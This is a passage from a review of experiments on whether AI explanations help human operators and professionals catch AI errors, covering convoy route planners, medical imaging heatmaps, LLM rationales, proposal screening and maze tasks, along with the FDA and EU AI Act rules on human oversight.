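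This is one of the clearest cases of a short reason helping people catch errors, even though the hazard it named was already on the map. It may have worked by showing people which fact to check. Someone who reads "Reroute to avoid Potential IED" knows which hazard prompted the recommendation and may remember the commander's message that it had cleared. Without the reason, they would first have to find the hazard on the map while also watching for enemies. Wright and colleagues also suggest that the reason kept people engaged and made them more confident about overruling RoboLeader.

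It didn't slow them down. Average decision times were 7.6 seconds with the bare notice and 7.5 with the reason.

### Why a little more detail brought the errors back

When the notice also gave the age of the report, people accepted 44% of wrong suggestions, more than twice as many as with the reason alone. Information overload, which Wright and colleagues had predicted, is not a very convincing explanation. People who saw the extra detail didn't report a heavier workload than the other groups, and they were less frustrated than those who saw only the reason.

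Wright and colleagues also suggest that the extra detail was ambiguous. Participants knew the number was the age of RoboLeader's information, but nobody had told them how to use it. They could have treated a report from an hour ago as fresh, or as old enough for the hazard to have cleared. They may have left the decision to RoboLeader because they couldn't interpret the number.

The notices also seem to have varied too little. In the first experiment, 15 of the 18 gave the information's age as one hour. Even if the other three had all come with wrong suggestions, the age could have helped people spot only half of the errors. The one-hour age appeared with both right and wrong suggestions from RoboLeader, and it may have reassured people that the information was recent.

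The group that made the best decisions, which saw the reason without the time, had the lowest average trust in RoboLeader. On a scale from 12 to 84, its average was 54.4, compared with 58.6 for the group that saw the bare notice and 61.6 for the group that saw the reason and time. Only the difference between the two groups that saw a reason was statistically significant.

Participants also had a sensible reason to accept suggestions they were unsure about, because the researchers had told them that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. A needless detour therefore put nobody in extra danger. People might check more carefully if a wrong detour could lead them into an ambush.

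### Why the second experiment found little effect

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the suggested route. RoboLeader's reasons were longer and listed three hazards, each marked high, medium or low according to its weight in the recommendation. The most detailed notices also gave the age of each report.

The three groups accepted between 15% and 25% of wrong suggestions, and the differences were not significant. Wright and colleagues conclude that reasons make less difference when operators know more about their surroundings. That sounds plausible, since people who saw only the notice accepted 17% of wrong suggestions, compared with 54% for their counterparts in the first experiment.

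But they also rejected far more right ones, 31% instead of 7%. Their d′ was nearly the same as in the first experiment (1.46 and 1.37), while c fell from 0.79 to −0.24. The fuller map made people much more willing to reject suggestions, but hardly better at choosing which ones. Wright and colleagues say this is probably because people now saw two pieces of information about the suggested route and one about the original, which gave them more reasons to turn a suggestion down, so they advise caution in comparing the experiments.

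The reason didn't help even though people had room to improve. They were right about 73% of the time in all three groups and rejected about a third of the correct suggestions. A better explanation might have prevented some of those mistakes. The longer notices may have been less useful because they no longer drew attention to a single hazard, but the experiments can't confirm this because the map and the notices changed together.

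### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

In other studies, operators chose between plans for uncrewed vehicles. Mercado and colleagues (2016) and a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues (2020), part of a project called IMPACT, used this task to compare displays based on the SAT levels. In each block of eight missions, the planner's top plan was wrong in three, so an operator who always chose it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

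In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) summarise both studies as showing that greater transparency helped people use the planner's advice more accurately without taking longer to decide. Some displays also mentioned uncertainty, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, and Tatasciore and colleagues report that this could help people accept more of the right plans.

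In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) showed participants the planner's calculations. The 193 participants, who were students and local residents, each completed 120 missions. For each mission, they chose between two vehicles that differed in travel time, fuel use, and how easily an enemy could spot them. The screen showed how important each factor was for the mission, as well as conditions along the way, such as a thunderstorm that would add 14 minutes to one vehicle's journey.

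A program called the Recommender labelled one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B, and recommended Plan A. All participants saw bar charts of its final scores and a table showing which vehicle it rated better on each measure. Half also saw how it had calculated the scores, with a symbol for each condition it used and the amount it added or subtracted for that condition.

The Recommender made mistakes by leaving out a condition or getting its effect wrong. Both kinds of mistake were visible on the fuller display. If the Recommender had missed the thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart. If it had added 10 minutes instead of 14, the chart showed 10 while the map showed 14. This display seems close to ideal for catching errors, since its explanation was faithful and anyone could check it against the map.

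The fuller display still didn't help people reject wrong plans. With a Recommender that was 90% reliable, people rejected 65% of wrong plans with the fuller display and 67% with the plainer one. The fuller display did help with right plans, where people succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 88% with the plainer one. Gegoff and colleagues counted a success only if people chose the right plan and also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate, because the Recommender could make a mistake and still pick the better vehicle.

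They also made correct decisions faster, taking 13.5 seconds on average with the fuller display and 18.0 with the plainer one. This is good only if people were checking more efficiently rather than checking less. With the fuller display, people using the 90% reliable Recommender rejected 65% of wrong plans, while those using a 65% reliable one rejected 76%. The display exposed the same kinds of error to both groups, but Gegoff and colleagues suspect that the people who met errors less often examined it less closely. The researchers didn't track where people looked, so they can't rule out that people read the calculations and misunderstood them.

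Only about 12 of the more reliable Recommender's 120 missions contained inaccurate information, and in some of those Plan A was still right. With so few cases, the study could have missed a small improvement in error recovery.

### Better discrimination without more errors caught

Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar result using displays that differed more. The low-transparency display showed only the weight given to each measure, while the high-transparency display also showed the comparisons and calculations. Each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with each display. The advice was right 75% of the time, and students had at most 25 seconds to decide.

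With the fuller display, people accepted more of the right plans, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the Recommender more, but they did not reject more of the wrong plans. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right plans from wrong ones, still rose significantly, and they became more inclined to agree with the advice.

d′ can rise even when operators catch no more errors, because it depends on how they treat both right and wrong advice. Suppose an operator rejects 70% of wrong plans and 20% of right ones. If a new display cuts the rejection rate for right plans to 10% and leaves the rate for wrong plans unchanged, d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.81 and c rises from 0.16 to 0.38. The operator now tells right plans from wrong ones better and rejects fewer right ones, but still accepts 30% of the wrong ones.

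Two other studies by members of the same group, one in which people also had a second task and one about time pressure, also found that transparency raised d′, mostly by helping people accept correct advice. But according to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency in a study by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) made people reject fewer wrong recommendations and lowered their d′.

### Does it help to show the planner's confidence?

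If people check less when a planner is usually right, a warning on doubtful cases might help them see when to check more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same experiment by showing half the participants whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Participants learned beforehand that these meant 90% and 60%. The two labels appeared about equally often, so roughly four in five wrong recommendations were labeled "somewhat" confident.

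People paid attention to the labels. When the Recommender was labeled only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more plans, both wrong and right. They were less willing to agree, but their d′, which measures how well they told right plans from wrong ones, was not significantly different from when the Recommender was labeled highly confident. People who saw the labels did no better than people who didn't. The labels also didn't make the fuller display more useful, although the researchers had expected people to study the calculations more carefully after a warning.

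Pilots in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) did benefit from seeing how confident a system was in its advice about ice on the aircraft. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots would have made better decisions by rejecting all of it. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following unless the operator has found a specific fault. Labeling such advice as low-confidence therefore helps only if it prompts the operator to look for a fault and the operator finds it.

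### Why these results are often more favourable

Research on automated planners has had better results than the experiments with lay participants. In both convoy experiments, accepting every suggestion would have been right two thirds of the time, and every group did better than that. In the used-car experiment, even the best group did worse than it would have by accepting every suggestion. Several features of the planner experiments probably helped.

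The participants knew the task. The convoy operators had to pass a test on it, and Gegoff's participants watched 40 minutes of instruction and completed 20 practice missions without the Recommender. Many people in the lay experiments had no comparable preparation for judging a car's price or a stranger's biography.

The operators also had the information they needed to find the right answer, which the used-car buyers often lacked. A convoy operator who reads that there may be a bomb can look for the commander's latest message about it. The researchers built errors into the experiments that people could detect, such as a hazard that had cleared or a storm missing from a chart, but a real planner might also fail because of something not shown on the screen.

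Gegoff and colleagues think the displays' icons and charts may explain why people decided faster, when some earlier studies with written explanations found no such benefit. Unlike a paragraph of text, a chart puts each number in a fixed place, so over 120 missions people can learn where to look.

But Gegoff's participants had all of these advantages and still caught no more errors with the fuller display. They had to compare several bars with the symbols on a map to find a mistake, but only had to see which vehicle the chart favoured to accept the recommendation. The display made both easier, and people may have used it mainly to agree more quickly. The reason shown in the first convoy experiment was easier to check, because it only required comparing one named hazard with the commander's messages. The effort a check takes probably matters more than how much of the reasoning is visible.

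The favourable record also comes partly from how researchers measure success. Papers in this field often report "the accuracy of automation use", which improves when people accept more right advice, even if they miss as many errors as before. That improvement is useful when rejecting good advice has serious consequences. If the operator's main job is to stop a bad plan, error recovery matters more, and only the reason shown in the first convoy experiment, which had 20 people in each group, clearly improved it.

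Most participants in the convoy and Recommender experiments were students, whose skills and motivation may differ from those of experienced operators. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear power plants and ship navigation, which generally found that the experts performed better with more transparency. However, those experts were often monitoring an automated system and intervening when necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting one recommendation at a time.

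## Do professionals catch more errors when the AI explains itself?

Explanations have not consistently helped professionals catch an AI's mistakes, although professionals should benefit more than students or online workers because they have more knowledge to check an explanation against. Workers at a Siemens factory caught more mistakes when the AI marked the suspected defect on a picture. But radiologists with similar markings caught slightly fewer, and people screening funding proposals followed the AI's rejections more often when it gave written reasons.

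### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme that funds startups working on social problems, gets more applications than its staff can easily read. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 of the 531 submissions to MIT Solve's 2024 health challenge. The screeners were 72 staff, reviewers and affiliates of the programme and 156 students.

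The screeners passed or failed each submission on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the startup had at least a prototype, and two were matters of opinion, such as whether the submission was worth an outside reviewer's time. The language model GPT-4 recommended passing 20 submissions and failing 28. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with a rationale of about 200 words for each criterion. An on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each submission.

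The experiment produced 3,002 decisions. The table shows how often they matched GPT-4's recommendation, including for people who never saw it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Fail, on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail, on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

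Most of the change came from the recommendation. The rationale added only two percentage points overall, but about 12 when GPT-4 rejected a submission on a matter of opinion. People working alone disagreed with most of those rejections.

The team has since rewritten the paper and changed its interpretation of the experiment. The 2024 version stresses "AI interaction expertise", the skill of questioning an AI's reasons. It reports that among people who had a rationale, those who clicked around a submission more were more likely to overrule a factual rejection. This is weak evidence, because people who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find grounds for overruling it.

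By contrast, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, present the experiment as a warning that explanations meant to strengthen human judgment increase compliance instead. They report that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with it. That figure matches the gap of 19 percentage points between people with a recommendation and people without one, so it does not measure the effect of the rationales.

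The versions also differ on how well the screeners chose. In the 2024 version, people who saw only recommendations selected better submissions, as rated by outside judges, than either of the other groups. The 2025 version reports that both AI conditions beat unaided screening, and that rationales brought no improvement over recommendations alone. Wright (2026) quotes a still newer version in the trade press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, and in that version, again, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. In all three versions, people who saw rationales chose no better than people who saw only recommendations.

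According to Wright's article, rationales "substantially" increased false rejections, meaning rejections of submissions that a panel of experts would have advanced. They also reduced successful overrides, in which a screener correctly overruled the AI. The article gives no rates for either, but across all overrides, right or wrong, people overruled 40% of GPT-4's rejections without a rationale and 35% with one. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, adds that rationales also led screeners to advance fewer weak submissions. If so, one effect of the rationales was to make screeners stricter, which would suit a fraud department better than a fund looking for unusual ideas.

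Familiarity with MIT Solve gave little protection against the AI's influence. The 2024 version found no significant difference between the programme's own people and the students in how the AI changed their overall pass rates. Staff know the programme's standards better than students do, but neither group can look up whether a proposal is good enough. Both have to judge it in a couple of minutes, with the AI's opinion already on the screen.

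### Marking the spot on an image

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested professionals on tasks with right answers. In the first of two experiments, 48 Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for faults such as a missing component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The control group saw only the score, while the other workers also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had located a possible defect.

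In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of a person's accuracy on images with a fault or lesion and their accuracy on images without one. d′ (sensitivity) and c (the criterion for rejecting a prediction) are rough estimates from the group averages.

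| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% | 2.61 | 0.21 |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 4.06 | 0.17 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 83.8% | 0.94 | 0.45 |

In the factory study, workers with heatmaps accepted more right predictions and overruled more wrong ones than workers without them. Both groups took about five seconds per picture. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 73% of the workers with heatmaps beat it.

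The radiologists also became more accurate with heatmaps, but for a different reason. They accepted more right predictions and overruled fewer wrong ones, so their reluctance to overrule the AI grew much more than their ability to spot its errors. Both the radiologists with heatmaps and those without found 90.4% of the images with lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI. The heatmaps mainly kept them from seeing lesions that weren't there. This is useful because a false alarm can lead to needless scans, but Senoner and colleagues had predicted that heatmaps would help experts overrule wrong predictions.

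A heatmap of a visible defect is easier to check than a written rationale. A worker who sees a highlighted spot can quickly compare it with the same spot on a faultless product and usually tell whether a component is missing, without relying on the AI's judgment. A screener who is told that a proposal is too vague has to go back to the whole proposal, and even then has only their own opinion to weigh against the AI's.

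The lung X-rays fall in between. The heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, but a faint shadow there may or may not be a lesion, and a radiologist who knows the AI suspects one may be more likely to see one. This explanation fits the results, but neither experiment tested it. Senoner and colleagues didn't try written explanations, and the factory and hospital tasks also differed in difficulty and in the kinds of mistakes the AI made.

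### When the heatmap should have given the AI away

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians explanations that should have revealed that a model was flawed. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

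For some patients, the AI was a reasonably accurate standard model. For others, the researchers had deliberately biased it, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that influenced them. When the model was biased, the heatmaps could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age rather than pneumonia.

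Without any AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how each display changed that, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps could have made things slightly worse or recovered more than half of the lost points, but probably not all of them.

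These clinicians knew a great deal about pneumonia, but to use the heatmaps they also had to know that an AI can learn an irrelevant shortcut, and that a highlight outside the lungs might be a sign of one. Two thirds of them were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. A Siemens worker didn't need this knowledge of AI, because the highlighted spot showed the condition of the product, while a highlighted bone showed clinicians only what the model was relying on.

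*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, with 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine as participants. One kind marked the relevant part of the patient's X-ray, and the other showed similar images from earlier cases. The researchers call the second kind a global explanation, although it also supported a diagnosis in a single case.

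When the AI was right, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with marked regions and 85.3% with comparison images. When the AI was wrong, doctors were wrong about three-quarters of the time with either display, and were right only 23.6% of the time with marked regions and 26.1% with comparison images. Marked regions also led doctors to spend less time considering the advice. If these rates held, marked regions would still give higher overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than a quarter of the time, because their advantage on right advice is much larger than their disadvantage on wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations caused doctors' errors on wrong advice or failed to prevent them.

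### Written reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of text explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients, each from a short description and a scan, and to type in their own answers. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

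Radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step argument, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures on which advice people followed support that conclusion less. The ranges in the table cover both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4. For the list, they count only the first diagnosis.

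| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step argument than with the list, but about as many as with the single diagnosis, which came with almost no explanation. The argument did make them more likely to accept right answers. GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave the argument, because asking it to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses.

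Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the explanation from the better advice. When they kept only the patients for whom GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were either correct in every format or incorrect in every format, the step-by-step argument no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also removes much of the evidence that the text itself caused the improvement. (A separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's advice was correct still favoured the step-by-step argument.)

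The poor result with the list is harder to interpret. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make doctors less likely to think of a sixth. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, seven with the list and four with the step-by-step argument, so some of the list errors may have been harder to spot. The radiologists had enough expertise to reject about seven in ten wrong diagnoses without a full explanation, and the experiment doesn't show that a longer argument improved on that.

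### Does expertise protect against a persuasive text?

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied people with different amounts of training, including 623 lay people who were asked to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. An explanation written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Showing only the prediction and a confidence level led to a gain of 8.6 points and a loss of 14.6. The explanation therefore increased both the benefit of correct AI advice and the harm of incorrect advice. Similarly, in the X-ray study *Fool Me Once?*, readers who weren't specialist radiologists agreed with the AI more often when it gave written reasons.

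The 153 primary care physicians in the same study had the harder task of naming a skin condition from a photograph without a list to choose from. Wrong AI suggestions hardly changed their accuracy, with or without explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors' training let them resist the AI's mistakes. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's text against it, while a lay person may use the same text to form an opinion first.

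That is plausible, but the experiment was a poor test of it. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, the physicians answered correctly in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong suggestions could not lower their accuracy much. The lay people started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the physicians' task avoids that problem. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were what Xu and colleagues call deferential, meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. This is better evidence that training matters, although the label covers both people who always copy the AI and people who ignore it but don't know the answer, since both get every case wrong when the AI is wrong.

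The physicians' accuracy rose most, by 25.8 percentage points, when they saw only the prediction and its confidence. It rose by 17.7 points when they saw the language model's explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that explanations reduced the gain, but it suggests that the text added little to what they already knew.

Doctors may find sources easier to use than arguments, because they can compare a source with the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant called CORA, which answers questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their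 accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Whether the physicians thought a source supported CORA's answer strongly predicted whether they changed their own. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a source supported it and in 34.0% if they thought none did. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 92.0% of cases if they thought no source supported CORA's, but in only 34.8% (8 of 23) if they thought one did.

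Chanda and colleagues describe this as a safety risk, and it would be one for the patients in those 15 cases. But following the sources made sense as a general policy. In 144 cases, a source seemed to support CORA's answer and either the physician or CORA, but not both, had started out right. CORA was right in 121 of them. The physicians ended up with 101 right answers, so they would have done better by adopting CORA's answer every time.

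The experiment doesn't show that the sources caused the switching. It didn't randomize apparent support, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, either. Even so, specialists who had to examine the evidence before deciding did not reliably recognize when a relevant source failed to settle the question.

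### Rules that assume a reviewer can review

US law treats the opportunity to check an AI's reasons as a safeguard. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on this exemption in 2022 and revised it in January 2026.

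The revised 2026 guidance keeps the condition, which the FDA can't remove because it is in the statute. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it has performed. It also relaxes the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More products that offer one answer with one set of reasons may therefore reach doctors without FDA review.

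The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the heatmap experiments concern products that the FDA would regulate anyway. CORA is a closer match, since it answers written questions and shows its sources. The physicians in that experiment saw and had to assess the basis for each recommendation, yet they still gave up right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The law requires the software to give doctors an opportunity to review the basis, and a developer could meet that condition without measuring how many errors doctors catch.

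The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a standard closer to what these experiments measure. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid, but it doesn't require systems to give a reason for every recommendation or state that giving one is enough for effective oversight.

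The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

In the MIT Solve experiment, written rationales increased agreement with the AI without improving decisions. This is a reason to ask for a test before accepting a developer's claim that rationales are evidence of effective oversight. The Siemens experiment is an equally good reason not to dismiss explanations altogether. The same kind of trial could settle whether explanations help with a particular product. The product's intended users would review a set of recommendations that includes known errors, with and without the explanation, and the trial would measure how many errors and how many correct recommendations they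 reject.

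## When can a person check the AI by reading its explanation?

The factory workers at Siemens could easily check the AI's heatmaps, but the screeners at MIT Solve had no such way to check its written reasons. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this kind of difference accounts for most of the conflicting results on explanations. According to the paper, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer, and most explanations don't make that possible.

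Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says the maze has a way through, and without an explanation the person has to solve it or take the AI's word for it. When the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and accept the answer if it never crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with the problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, where finding a solution can take an extremely long time but checking one is quick. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once.

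The table shows four of their examples, slightly adapted.

| AI's answer | Explanation | Does it let a person verify the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| This maze has a way through. | The route, drawn on the maze | Yes, by following the line |
| Einstein was born in Ulm. | The sentence giving his birthplace, highlighted in a trusted source | Yes, by reading the sentence |
| This film review is positive. | Highlighted praise for the special effects | No, because the review ends by calling the film terrible |
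| This defendant will reoffend. | How much age and other details counted | No, because nobody can know yet |

The same form of explanation can help a person check one answer but not another. Highlighted text can confirm where Einstein was born because a single sentence can state it, but a few highlighted words of praise don't show that a whole film review is positive.

Whether a person can check the AI also depends on the question. Suppose the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the route to the recommended exit would help little, while drawing the shortest routes to all three would help a lot. That fits the LSAT result, where people did well with notes on all four options. But the person would still have to trust that each route was the shortest, which is much harder to check than whether it crosses a wall.

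Verification can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers and an AI that is right 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time without the AI, and can always recognise when the AI is right, would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the person and AI together did no better than whichever of them performed best alone. In three others the pair did better, but a recommendation with a confidence score worked just as well. The remaining five explanations allowed verification, and in all five the pair did better than either the person or the AI alone. This evidence is weaker because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and whether a written argument lets someone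 verify an answer is partly a matter of opinion.

### Does the explanation have to be faithful?

Fok and Weld also claim that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. An AI might reach an answer by something like a hunch and construct a proof afterwards. If the proof holds, the answer is right, however the AI found it. A complete list of the weights in a large linear model would be a faithful explanation, but nobody could use it to verify the answer.

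This is convincing for one decision, but most operators make hundreds. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a faithful explanation might teach operators where the AI tends to fail. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do in related cases.

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that practice with explanations teaches people to predict an AI's answers. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could alter examples and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed. They later predicted the model's answers only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help, even with linear models. Baer and colleagues gave people 20 practice cases with feedback. Only the group whose highlighting was completely correct learned to predict the AI better than chance, which it did by the seventh case.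 The group with 85% correct highlighting never clearly did. That analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds, a mostly faithful explanation may teach people very little about how to predict the AI.

The most encouraging result comes from *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which tested models that predict features people can understand and correct. Participants generally made fewer corrections as they gained experience with the model. But when it got the features wrong, lay participants kept making about two corrections per case, so they seem to have learned where to intervene. They may have managed this only because they could recognise a wrong feature.

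Knowing more about a system can also fail to help. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people who better understood how a writing assistant worked didn't correct its planted errors more consistently. If anything, they accepted more of them, and their letters contained more grammatical mistakes. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests why it may be hard to gain understanding by reading. It assumes that people learn mainly from the checks they make, and very little from explanations they read without checking. If this assumption is right, verifiability also matters for learning.

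### Testing the idea with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to find the one true exit among four in each maze. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to people's 83.5% accuracy in pilot studies. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

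Some people saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions such as "left, left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the highlighted line than with no explanation, and they were also more accurate overall in an exploratory analysis. The line made no difference on easy mazes, probably because people could solve them about as quickly as they could check the path. It made no clear difference on medium mazes either, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected one.

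The written directions described the same kind of path but didn't help at any maze size. On medium and hard mazes, people accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the highlighted line. The word "up" reads the same whether or not a wall is in the way, so to find an error, a person has to trace each direction on the maze without losing their place in the list or the maze. A highlighted line is already drawn on the maze, so a person can see where it crosses a wall.

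People accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the directions as with no explanation, whereas many written rationales in other experiments made people accept more errors. The directions may have been less persuasive because they give no argument for the answer.

Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations that a person can check. If only one exit is reachable, any path to another exit has to cross a wall, so a person can spot a wrong suggestion by following the path shown with it, and a correct suggestion can always be shown with a path that crosses no walls. A moderator who reads that a hotel review "mentions no detail of the stay" cannot tell from that sentence whether the review is fake, because the sentence can also be true of a genuine review.

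Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making the flaw more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions, but each saw only three, for a total of 45 decisions. A more serious limitation is that a system able to change the colour at the right point has already detected its own error, so a designer could make it try again instead.

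The researchers had earlier started two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the text that supported the AI's answer was highlighted. They stopped these studies early because the effect didn't seem large. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched the passages, so checking was probably easy without the highlighting. These questions resemble Fok and Weld's example of Einstein's birthplace. An explanation that lets a person verify the answer may therefore still add little if the person could have found the evidence almost as quickly alone.

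In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), Vasconcelos says that few explanation techniques take much less work to check than doing the task, and suggests that "maybe we need to build some."

### When is a check worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, the rule is to check when

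p × d × L > e

- p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong.
- d is the chance that checking finds the error.
- L is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation.
- e is the effort of checking, in the same units as the loss.

Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, checking catches 60% of the errors, and each accepted error costs $50. Checking a recommendation then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × $50, or $3, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

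Over 100 recommendations, skipping every check lets through 10 errors, for a loss of 500. Making every check, at an effort of 5 each, takes 500 in effort and still lets through 4 errors, which add 200, for a total loss of 700. If an explanation cuts the effort to 2 per check, the total falls to 400. The operator who skipped the checks when each took an effort of 5 accepted every error, but she wasn't careless, because checking would have increased the total loss.

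The same sentence that makes checking easier could also make it seem unnecessary. If a plausible reason convinces her that the chance of error is only 4%, a check seems worth 1.2, and she skips even the easy one.

The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. Suppose checking leads her to reject 5% of correct recommendations, and she loses 50 each time. That reduces the value of a check by 0.9 × 0.05 × 50, or 2.25, to 0.75. Fok and Weld add that when a correct answer comes with a faulty explanation, even a person who doesn't reject the answer has to solve the problem from scratch.

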